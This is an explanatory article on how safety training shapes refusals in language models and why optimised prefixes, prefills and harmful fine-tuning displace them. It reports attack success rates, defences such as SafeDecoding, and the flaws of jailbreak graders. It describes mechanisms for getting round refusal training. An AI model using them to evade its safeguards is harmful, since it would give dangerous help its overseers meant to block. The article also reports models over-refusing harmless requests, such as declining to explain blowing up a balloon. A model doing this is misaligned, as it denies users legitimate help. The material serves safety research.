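# Why optimised prefixes that imitate templates can displace refusals and disclaimers in language models

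## How chat models are trained to refuse, and what an optimised prefix is

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer users' messages. Developers also train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help and to put warnings before some of their answers. This training mostly works, but a program can search for text that, when added to the prompt, makes a refusal or warning less likely and another response more likely. Many such texts look like random words. Others resemble ordinary writing, such as a lesson, a heading or part of the model's own chat format, and it is less obvious why these would affect a refusal. The explanation depends on how a model produces text and how safety training changes that process.

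### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and each factor depends on everything that came before. For three tokens:

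P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The prompt and the response form one sequence, and the model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. Standard generation does not remove a token once the model has produced it, so the start of a response affects everything after it. A response tends to continue as a refusal if it starts with an apology, and as a list of steps if it starts with "Step 1".

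A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since one quiz question often follows another. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

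### Teaching a model to refuse

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and trains the base model further to predict those responses. The training still uses next-token prediction, but it normally adjusts the model only on the response tokens. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, says that if such pairs make up about 5 per cent of the training examples, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts.

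Models can learn crude rules from such examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models of seven to nine billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Most of the safety examples gave a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") followed by a reason. After training on that format, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2 per cent of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, but also with only 39 per cent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It apologised and declined when asked how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim deleted the stock statement and kept the reason, compliance rose to 71 per cent on the harmless set and stayed at 2 per cent on AdvBench, although it rose from 2 to 6 per cent on a second harmful set. Moving the statement from the start of the response to the end raised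 harmless compliance to 60 per cent. The model had apparently learned to associate the opening statement with surface features of the request, such as the words "blow up".

Models trained only on refusals also learn to refuse harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that three such models were refusing more than 80 per cent of harmless requests within ten training steps, and two others reached that level by step 30. With ordinary answers mixed into the training data, the best versions refused roughly 90 to 93 per cent of harmful prompts, but also 14 to 23 per cent of harmless ones.

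In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a text token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses scores for whole responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The difference between two scores predicts how often a person would prefer one response to the other. The chat model then generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the people comparing responses prefer refusals over responses that give harmful instructions, refusals score higher on prompts that ask for such instructions.

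Without a penalty, this process can push a model towards strange text that the reward model scores highly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty is usually a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next token and 0.1 to everything else, while another gives 0.5 to each, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though researchers often call it one.

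Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(c|x)/π₀(c|x) − log π(r|x)/π₀(r|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both become less probable. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the rejected response losing more, and that some of the lost probability may go to text that appears in neither response.

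The preference pairs used for safety training can be very simple. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is the model's ordinary response. The model's developers tried refusals written by people, but found that the model gave these low probability, so training towards them inflated the refusal rate and damaged other abilities. They got better results by instructing the model to refuse and using the refusals it produced.

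The training method also affects how a model computes refusals internally. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and a method related to DPO on three models. Fine-tuning on safety reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation in all three. An explanation that fits one aligned model (a base model with this further training) may therefore fit another less well.

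Refusal training also does not affect all inputs equally. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave several models 200 harmful requests in English and in translated variants, across 60 languages in all. They measured the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge (here another language model) finds that the response gave the harmful answer. The rate rose from zero in English to 13.7 per cent after translation for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, but fell from 13.0 to 5.3 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

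### The chat template

All of this training uses a fixed format, the chat template, which turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose, mark where each message starts and ends. Each message also has a role, usually system (the developer's instructions), user or assistant. Many templates add a role for the output of tools such as a search engine.

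In a harmless example from Lambert, the prompt opens with a special token that starts a message, followed by the word "system" and an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. Another special token closes the message. The same two tokens enclose the word "user" and the question of how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The prompt ends with the start token and the word "assistant". The model then writes its answer ("Oh just 6", in one version) and the closing token, at which point the program stops generating text. Other developers use different tokens. Llama 3, for instance, puts the name of the role between two header tokens.

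Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) describe in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* how the roles contain very different kinds of text during training. System text is authoritative, and the training examples show the model obeying it. Training optimises the assistant text, which mostly shows the model being helpful within its limits. User and tool text comes from outside and may contain typos, rudeness or harmful requests. The role markers are only tokens in the sequence, though, and researchers disagree about how far a model relies on them rather than on the style of the writing.

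### Refusals and disclaimers

A refusal declines the request, often starting with an apology or "I cannot". A disclaimer is a warning or a statement of limits, and an answer may follow it. If someone asks how to treat a mild sunburn, "I can't give medical advice" is a refusal, while "I'm not a doctor, but cool water usually helps" contains a disclaimer and an answer. Refusals and disclaimers are easy to confuse because both tend to come in the opening, the first few tokens of the response.

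Some real responses both refuse a request and give the information. In 2023 a user asked how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. The model refused to explain "how to harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being", but later in the same response it listed the kill command among some useful tools. A judge that looked only at the first sentence would score this as a refusal, while one that looked for the information might not.

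OpenAI trained its older models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, but its newer training deliberately allows responses in between. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, introduced with GPT-5, which teaches a model to choose among a direct answer, an answer limited to a safe level of detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A fully helpful but clearly unsafe response therefore gets a reward of zero, while a courteous refusal with a useful suggestion can get a substantial one.

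### Prefixes and prefills

An optimised prefix is text, found by automatic search, that makes a target response more likely when placed before the request in the prompt. If the text is placed after the request, it is called an optimised suffix. Often the search optimises only for a target opening, a few non-refusing tokens at the start of the response.

A prefill is text that someone writes at the start of the assistant's message, after the last role marker, whereas an optimised prefix goes in the prompt. Suppose the request is for a bread recipe and the target opening is "Lesson 1: Flour". With a prefill, those words are already in the assistant's message, and the model continues from them as if it had written them, however improbable they were. With an optimised prefix, the assistant's message is still empty, and the altered prompt has to make the model produce those words itself. A prefill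 therefore shows what a model does after a given opening, but not how likely the model was to produce that opening. It also requires access to the assistant's part of the template, which a person typing into an ordinary chat window does not have.

### Where optimised prompts came from

The technique began as a way of finding out what models know. Hand-written prompts gave uneven results, and a bad one could lead researchers to underestimate what a model knew. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) therefore used a program to choose the words in prompts for BERT and RoBERTa, models trained to fill in blanks in a text. One task was to judge whether a film review was favourable. The best template for RoBERTa put the meaningless string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. RoBERTa then classified 91 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with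 85 per cent when the template used a sensible sentence about the movie. The model had no further training, so the string brought out an ability it already had.

In 2023 several groups applied automatic search to the newer models that write free text. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) treated auditing as a search for inputs that produce a specified kind of unwanted behaviour. One of their harmless cases was French text that a model continues in English. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) connected aligned models with a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a neural network misbehave, and argued that training that ignores such inputs was unlikely to remove the risk. Zou and colleagues published a related search method that year, and much of the later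 work uses it.

Auditors search for such text because human testers try only what occurs to them, and a failure is easier to fix before release. Researchers also use the search to study refusals, since a small change to the prompt that removes a refusal is a clue to what the refusal depended on. The same kind of search can also make responses less harmful. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) did this by adjusting the numerical representation of a prompt, which eliminated nearly all the responses that a moderation service had flagged in five models. Finding a failure this way does not show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

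A garbled prompt can affect a model much like an ordinary one. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for strings that a model would continue in the same way as a normal sentence, using KL divergence to measure how closely the continuations matched. For a sentence about Tom playing nicely in the grass, the search returned a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie". The most influential token in both the sentence and the string was the full stop at the end.

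They then used linear probes to test whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, differ between the two kinds of prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a weighted sum of activations. The probes told optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even when they could use only a few activations. But setting those activations to zero disturbed the model about as much on natural prompts as on optimised ones in most layers, so the model may not use the difference the probes detected. Shin and colleagues had given a related warning in 2020 that a probe's success does not prove that the model has the knowledge being probed for.

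### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why a prefix can displace a refusal or disclaimer. All four can be true at once, but they imply different fixes.

- Refusal is decided in the first few words. Safety training changes mainly the opening of the response, so once a different opening is in place, little holds the model back.
- The model recognises harm, but the recognition does not decide the answer. A probe can find the signal in the activations while the response goes ahead regardless.
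- The model judges who is speaking by style. Text that sounds like the system or the assistant gets the corresponding treatment, whatever the role markers indicate.
- A prefix changes what kind of text the model expects. After the heading of a worksheet, the likely continuation is a worksheet, and worksheets seldom begin with an apology.

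## How a refusal, a disclaimer and a target opening compete

Under each of the four explanations, a prefix changes how likely the model is to produce each opening. The probabilities of all possible openings sum to one, so whatever causes the change, raising the probability of one opening lowers the combined probability of the others.

### One total of probability

At each step, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of token a, then

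P(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

The log-odds between two tokens are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Both probabilities have the same sum underneath, so it cancels:

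ln(P(a) / P(b)) = z(a) − z(b)

Log-odds of 0 mean that the two tokens are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Log-odds can also be used to compare openings of several tokens, where the probability of each opening is the product of its token probabilities.

In an invented example, a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for bread recipes. Its response to such a request starts with "Sorry" (a refusal) with probability 0.90, "Note" (a disclaimer, such as "Note that I have never baked") with probability 0.07, and "Lesson" (the target opening) with probability 0.03. Text added to the prompt then raises the logit of "Lesson" by 4 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. This multiplies the weight of "Lesson" in the softmax by e⁴, or about 54.6. The three weights now total about 2.61, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities.

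| Opening | Probability before | Weight after the change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ("Sorry") | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Disclaimer ("Note") | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Target ("Lesson") | 0.03 | 1.64 | 0.63 |

The log-odds of the target against the refusal rise by 4, from −3.4 to 0.6. The disclaimer's probability falls in the same proportion as the refusal's, although the added text did not change the disclaimer's logit. Subtracting 4 from the logits of "Sorry" and "Note" instead would have given the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. We therefore cannot determine from the output probabilities alone whether a prefix promotes the target or suppresses the refusal, which is one reason the explanations are hard to tell apart.

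The same addition raises an opening's probability much less if that opening starts out very unlikely. If "Lesson" had begun at 0.0003, adding 4 would have raised it only to about 0.016. Raising it to one half would take an addition of about 8.1, compared with 3.5 in the example. The effect also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, refusals become gradually rarer as the target's logit rises. If it always takes the most likely token, the opening doesn't change until the addition passes 3.4, after which every response opens with "Lesson".

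The probability of a full response is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose the invented model completes the recipe with probability 0.9 once it has written "Lesson". The full target response has a probability of 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 before the change and 0.63 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57 after it.

The 0.9 must be the combined probability of every wording of the recipe. One exact text of 100 tokens would have a probability of 0.9 only if each token had a probability of about 0.999. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) found much lower values in two Llama base models, where the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, in both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. At about 0.5 per token, any particular 100-token text is extremely unlikely, even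 when some answer of the same kind is nearly certain.

### Disclaimers that come before an answer

A response can also reach the recipe from one of the other openings. The total probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

P(answer) = Σ P(opening) × P(answer | opening)

Suppose the invented model gives the recipe after 2 per cent of refusal openings, 50 per cent of disclaimers and 90 per cent of target openings. Before the change, the user gets the recipe with probability 0.08, of which refusals contribute 0.018, disclaimers 0.035 and target openings 0.027. The recipe therefore most often follows a disclaimer. After the change, the contributions are 0.007, 0.013 and 0.565, and the total is about 0.59.

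A disclaimer doesn't withhold information, so it protects less than a refusal, and someone who wants only the information has no need to displace it. Optimising a prefix to make a target opening more likely will usually make disclaimers rarer anyway, because the probabilities of all possible openings add up to one. A disclaimer may still be useful, for example when a reader who sees "I'm not a doctor" checks the advice elsewhere.

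Chat models also add disclaimers less often than they once did, at least on medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 such questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and early 2025. Disclaimers such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice" appeared in 26.3 per cent of responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The average was 12.4 per cent for the 2023 models, 7.5 per cent for those from 2024 and 0.97 per cent for the four from 2025.

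Disclaimer rates varied widely by model and topic. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2 per cent of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 80.7 per cent of questions about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those about the safety of medicines. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, so the share of answers with some kind of warning was probably higher. Because disclaimers have become less common, a missing one is weak evidence that a prefix had an effect unless the same model adds a disclaimer to the same question without the prefix.

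### Refusal tokens that stay near the top

In the bread example, the refusal still has a probability of 0.35 when it is no longer the most likely opening. Something similar happens in real models. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the probabilities of the first response token in several models under attack. With an optimised suffix in the prompt, the early open chat model Vicuna-7B gave "Sure" by far the highest probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the most likely tokens. The paper calls these tokens "safety disclaimers", although its main example, "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request", is a refusal.

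They took this as a sign that the model had some awareness of the attack, but the evidence for that is weak. The softmax gives every token some probability, so only the refusal tokens' high rank is informative, and "I" and "As" also begin many ordinary answers. Still, if refusal tokens are close behind the top token, a modest increase in their probability should bring them back to first place, which is what *SafeDecoding* set out to do.

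The method needs a second copy of the model, which Xu and colleagues called the expert. They collected 36 harmful requests, had the original model write refusals to them, and fine-tuned the copy on the result. When a user sends a request, both models compute probabilities for the first token. The program keeps only tokens that rank high in both lists and gives each a new score:

new score = p + α × (p′ − p)

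Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the correction (3 in the main experiments). A token's score rises if the expert gives it a higher probability than the original model does. The program rescales the scores to add up to 1 and picks the first token. It repeats this for the second token, and then the original model continues alone.

On Vicuna, this defence cut the success rate of the search attack by Zou and colleagues from 100 to 4 per cent, and that of DeepInception, a hand-written template, from 100 to 0 per cent. Responses took 7 per cent longer. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness scored out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63. The expert alone scored 3.46 because it also tended to refuse harmless requests.

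The results were weaker for Dolphin, a model without the usual refusal training. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and the average harm score of the responses rose slightly. That fits the arithmetic, since a model that seldom refuses has little refusal probability to amplify. Xu and colleagues also noted that in 31 of 250 responses the model first rejected the request and then agreed, so an answer was still possible after an opening refusal.

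*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes a later method that does not need the expert. Gu, Wang and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. All of its refusals started with "I", and 96 per cent started with "I cannot fulfill". Their method records how often each first token occurs in a model's refusals, samples the first token of every new response from those frequencies, and lets the model generate the rest. They report much less harmful output under eight kinds of attack, with almost no added time. They fixed only one token because longer forced openings made ordinary responses worse. An ordinary answer can also start with "I" ("I recommend strong flour"), so refusal and answer compete at the second token, where "cannot" is more likely than it was before.

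### Counting refusals and answers

An attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as a harmful answer. The simplest judge is a list of phrases. *SafeDecoding* used a list that included "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "I cannot" and "I do not". It counted any response containing a listed phrase as a refusal and every other response as a successful attack.

Such a keyword list counts some answers as refusals. "As an AI, I have never tasted bread, but here is the recipe" counts as a refusal, and so does a complete recipe containing "I do not recommend opening the oven early". Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found that models that write out their reasoning first often used words like "illegal" or "unethical" in that reasoning, which triggered the keyword match, but still gave the harmful answer.

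Matching responses against a phrase list also counts some failed attacks as successes. In a hand-labelled set of 1,440 responses, Yang found that only 60 per cent of those that keyword matching flagged as harmful really were. *SafeDecoding* reports that Llama 2, with a defence that splits the words of the prompt into smaller tokens, had an attack success rate of 40 per cent under DeepInception. But a GPT-4 judge gave the responses an average harm score of 1.16, on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). With that average, at most 4 per cent of the responses could have scored 5.

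Some harmless responses contain no apology such as "I'm sorry". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes one type, which gives general information but no specific guidance. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages limited answers of this kind. An evaluation that detects refusals by searching for a list of phrases would count all of these responses as successful attacks.

Some researchers therefore grade refusal and harm separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did this for a base model's responses to unsafe requests. Of the responses that did not refuse, the grader labelled 62 per cent harmful. The share was 69 per cent when the response began with "Okay", but 1 per cent when a line break came before that word. These figures overstate the harm, since they include responses that only start to comply or just repeat the request.

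StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, also scores the quality of the answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a language model decide whether a response refuses, then rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that does not refuse and gets ratings of 2 and 3 has rescaled values of 0.25 and 0.5, for a score of 0.375. One of their examples laughs gleefully, promises to help and then only breaks the request into quoted fragments. It gets zero, although two other automatic graders classed it as a success.

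To test the StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.484 on average, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank attack methods in the wrong order. Its ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

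Part of the gap arose because some attacks make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 attack methods to the requests they gave Dolphin, which answers willingly without them, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower response quality in both tests. In the bread example, such a method would raise the 0.03 but lower the 0.9, and a count of refusals would show only the increase.

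### Where graders disagree

Researchers also disagree about how to classify a disclaimer followed by an answer. Kim and Kim told their judge to label a response a refusal if it includes any disclaimer, "even if it later provides the requested information". *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, instead counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. "I'm not a doctor, but cool water usually helps" is therefore a refusal under the first rule and an answer under the second. Kim and Kim wrote their rule to find needless caution on harmless requests, where it is the stricter choice, but on harmful requests it would make a model look safer than it is.

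In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 recent models. They classified each response by what it delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or announce compliance and then refuse. By this measure, the models complied fully 17 per cent of the time and partly another 4 per cent. Two people who classified a sample of 100 responses agreed on every one, and the language model that judged the full set matched their labels on 95.

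Few graders do that well on responses to attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on the same human-labelled responses. On one set, StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5 per cent of responses, and JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed on 92.3 per cent. A second set left out explicit refusals, and only 73 of its 330 responses were real successes. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right on 85.5 per cent of that set, but labelling every response a failure would have been right on 78 per cent. About a third of the responses the judge flagged as successes were harmless.

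An opening apology can change a language model's verdict on which of two otherwise identical texts is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models on pairs of texts that differed only in an apology at the start. In one pair, both texts contained the same tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, so the correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time. Command R Plus was nearly unaffected, and the smaller Command R tended to prefer the version without the apology. In a more realistic test with responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses usually changed its win rate by much less, at most 15 percentage points.

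Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did a similar test with responses that three small language models had correctly judged harmful. Adding a refusal sentence before the unchanged text reversed between 39 and 88 per cent of the verdicts. HarmBench's classifier, which was trained for this task, changed its verdict in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Language models can also combine a refusal with an answer on their own, as in the 31 responses from *SafeDecoding*, so this error can occur without anyone trying to deceive the judge.

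*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, is the most pessimistic audit. People checked 6,642 responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22 per cent (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). On a balanced selection from this set, four other graders did little better than chance. The cases were hard by design because one grader had already flagged them all, so the result does not contradict the much higher accuracy that Mu found on broader sets. Schwinn and colleagues also used a different standard of harm, which counted answers with disclaimers as harmful, and also instructions that would not work, provided the model was trying to comply.

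Such errors matter most for attacks that try many times. In the bread example, the full target response has a probability of only 0.027 with the original prompt, but the chance of getting it at least once in 100 independent attempts is about 94 per cent. False alarms also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests after 100 attempts at each. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues studied made up to 10,000 attempts per request. On a small Gemma model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they compared, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

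The correction uses the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Gao measured a precision of 0.835 for the HarmBench classifier, so a reported success rate of 50 per cent would fall to about 42. This leaves out the harmful answers that the judge misses. Recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and dividing by recall as well gives a fuller estimate:

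estimated rate = reported rate × precision / recall

The classifier's recall was 0.974, so this changes little. But one of the small language models had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of only 0.174. If the success rate measured with that model were 10 per cent, the estimated true rate would be 54 per cent. Neither precision nor recall can safely be assumed to stay the same in a new experiment, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are and recall on what they look like. A prefix that adds or removes disclaimers can therefore alter the measured success rate even if the model being tested gives as many harmful answers as before.

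## The view that refusal is decided in the first few words

The simplest of the four explanations is that safety training teaches a model little more than how to begin its response to a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training changes the model's predictions mainly for the first few response tokens. Such a model looks safe in ordinary tests because it nearly always opens with a refusal and then continues it. If the response starts differently, the model behaves much like one that never had the training.

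### What a refusal phrase does by itself

Qi and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a chat model from Google, began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

They then gave the same instructions to the base versions of the two models and prefilled the responses with various refusal phrases. A GPT-4 judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

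| Prefilled words | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base (%) | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without any prefill, the aligned version of Llama gave harmful responses 0 per cent of the time, and the aligned version of Gemma did so 2.1 per cent of the time. Prefilling the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" therefore made the base models almost as safe as the aligned ones by this measure. This is probably because people who write those words seldom go on to comply, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text.

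Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by only making a refusal phrase likely at the start, since the base model can already produce the rest of the refusal. The table doesn't show that real training takes the shortcut, so Qi and colleagues also compared aligned and base models token by token.

### Where aligned and base models differ

For this comparison they needed harmful answers, which aligned models rarely write. They generated one for each of the 330 instructions with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position k in an answer, they gave both models the request x and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, and measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were:

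D(k) = KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here π is the aligned model, π₀ is the base model, and the dot stands for every possible next token. In an invented example, the aligned model has a 0.9 probability of starting its response to a request about bread with the token "Sorry", and the base model has a 0.05 probability. With all other tokens grouped together, the divergence is about 2.4. After the words "Lesson 1: Flour and", the aligned model gives "water" a probability of 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.55, so the divergence is only about 0.005. The aligned model has learned to avoid starting the lesson, but once the lesson is under way, it predicts nearly the same words as the base model.

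In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the measured divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 at later positions.

The decline alone is weak evidence about safety, and a prefill is a more direct test. A chat model opens its responses differently from a base model for many reasons, including tone and layout. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the difference between aligned and base models also fades during a response in settings unrelated to safety.

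Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1 per cent with five tokens, 51.5 per cent with ten and 57.0 per cent with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, which is consistent with the view. But even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43 per cent of the responses did not get the top harm score. Some of those may have been less harmful or poor answers, but the model may also have some protection beyond the opening.

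Further training can also remove refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with answers, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, and after six updates the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of this kind raised the rate to 88.9 per cent, but adding a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens kept it to 4.6 per cent. The penalty preserved nearly all the refusals, as long as the response was not prefilled.

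### Newer models

Models released after Llama 2 (2023) and the first Gemma models (early 2024) show the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled responses to AdvBench requests with 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Refusal rates fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025). Claude Sonnet 4 was more robust, but its refusal rate fell below 25 per cent with a 100-token prefill. With a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusal rate was between 0 and 1.3 per cent on four sets of harmful requests.

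Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". This method can miss harmless responses, so the true loss of safety may be smaller. Bach and colleagues also found high attack success rates with long prefills: 90.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1 per cent for Qwen-3-8B-Instruct. The rate for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat was only 23.0 per cent, so newer models are not necessarily more robust to long prefills.

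### Why training seldom rewards recovery

A model could in principle learn to write "Lesson 1: Flour" and then refuse to continue. Qi and colleagues argue that neither of the usual training stages teaches this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, and hardly anyone would write an example that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start, so it gets almost no reward for recovering from one.

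A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Treat the bread recipe as the harm to avoid, and suppose that the model chooses between two tokens, a and b. It picks a with probability p, and the recipe follows with probability h(a) after one token and h(b) after the other. If training raises the logit of a slightly, the probability of a recipe changes at the rate

p × (1 − p) × (h(a) − h(b))

Suppose a response starts with "Lesson" with probability 0.7 and "Sorry" with probability 0.3, and a recipe follows 90 per cent of the time after "Lesson" and 2 per cent after "Sorry". The probability of a recipe then rises with the logit of "Lesson" at a rate of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.18, so training against the recipe pushes that logit down strongly. For a later choice between "flour" and "meal", the rate is zero if the recipe is equally likely after both.

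Recovery after "Lesson 1: Flour" would be valuable, since "Sorry" at that point could still prevent the recipe. But if the model writes "Sorry" there only once in 1,000 times, the signal for recovery is 0.7 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.88, where 0.7 is the chance of reaching that point. This is about 0.0006, or 300 times weaker than the signal at the opening. The signal shrinks further as training makes "Lesson" rarer. If "Lesson" falls to one in 1,000, the signal falls below one in a million.

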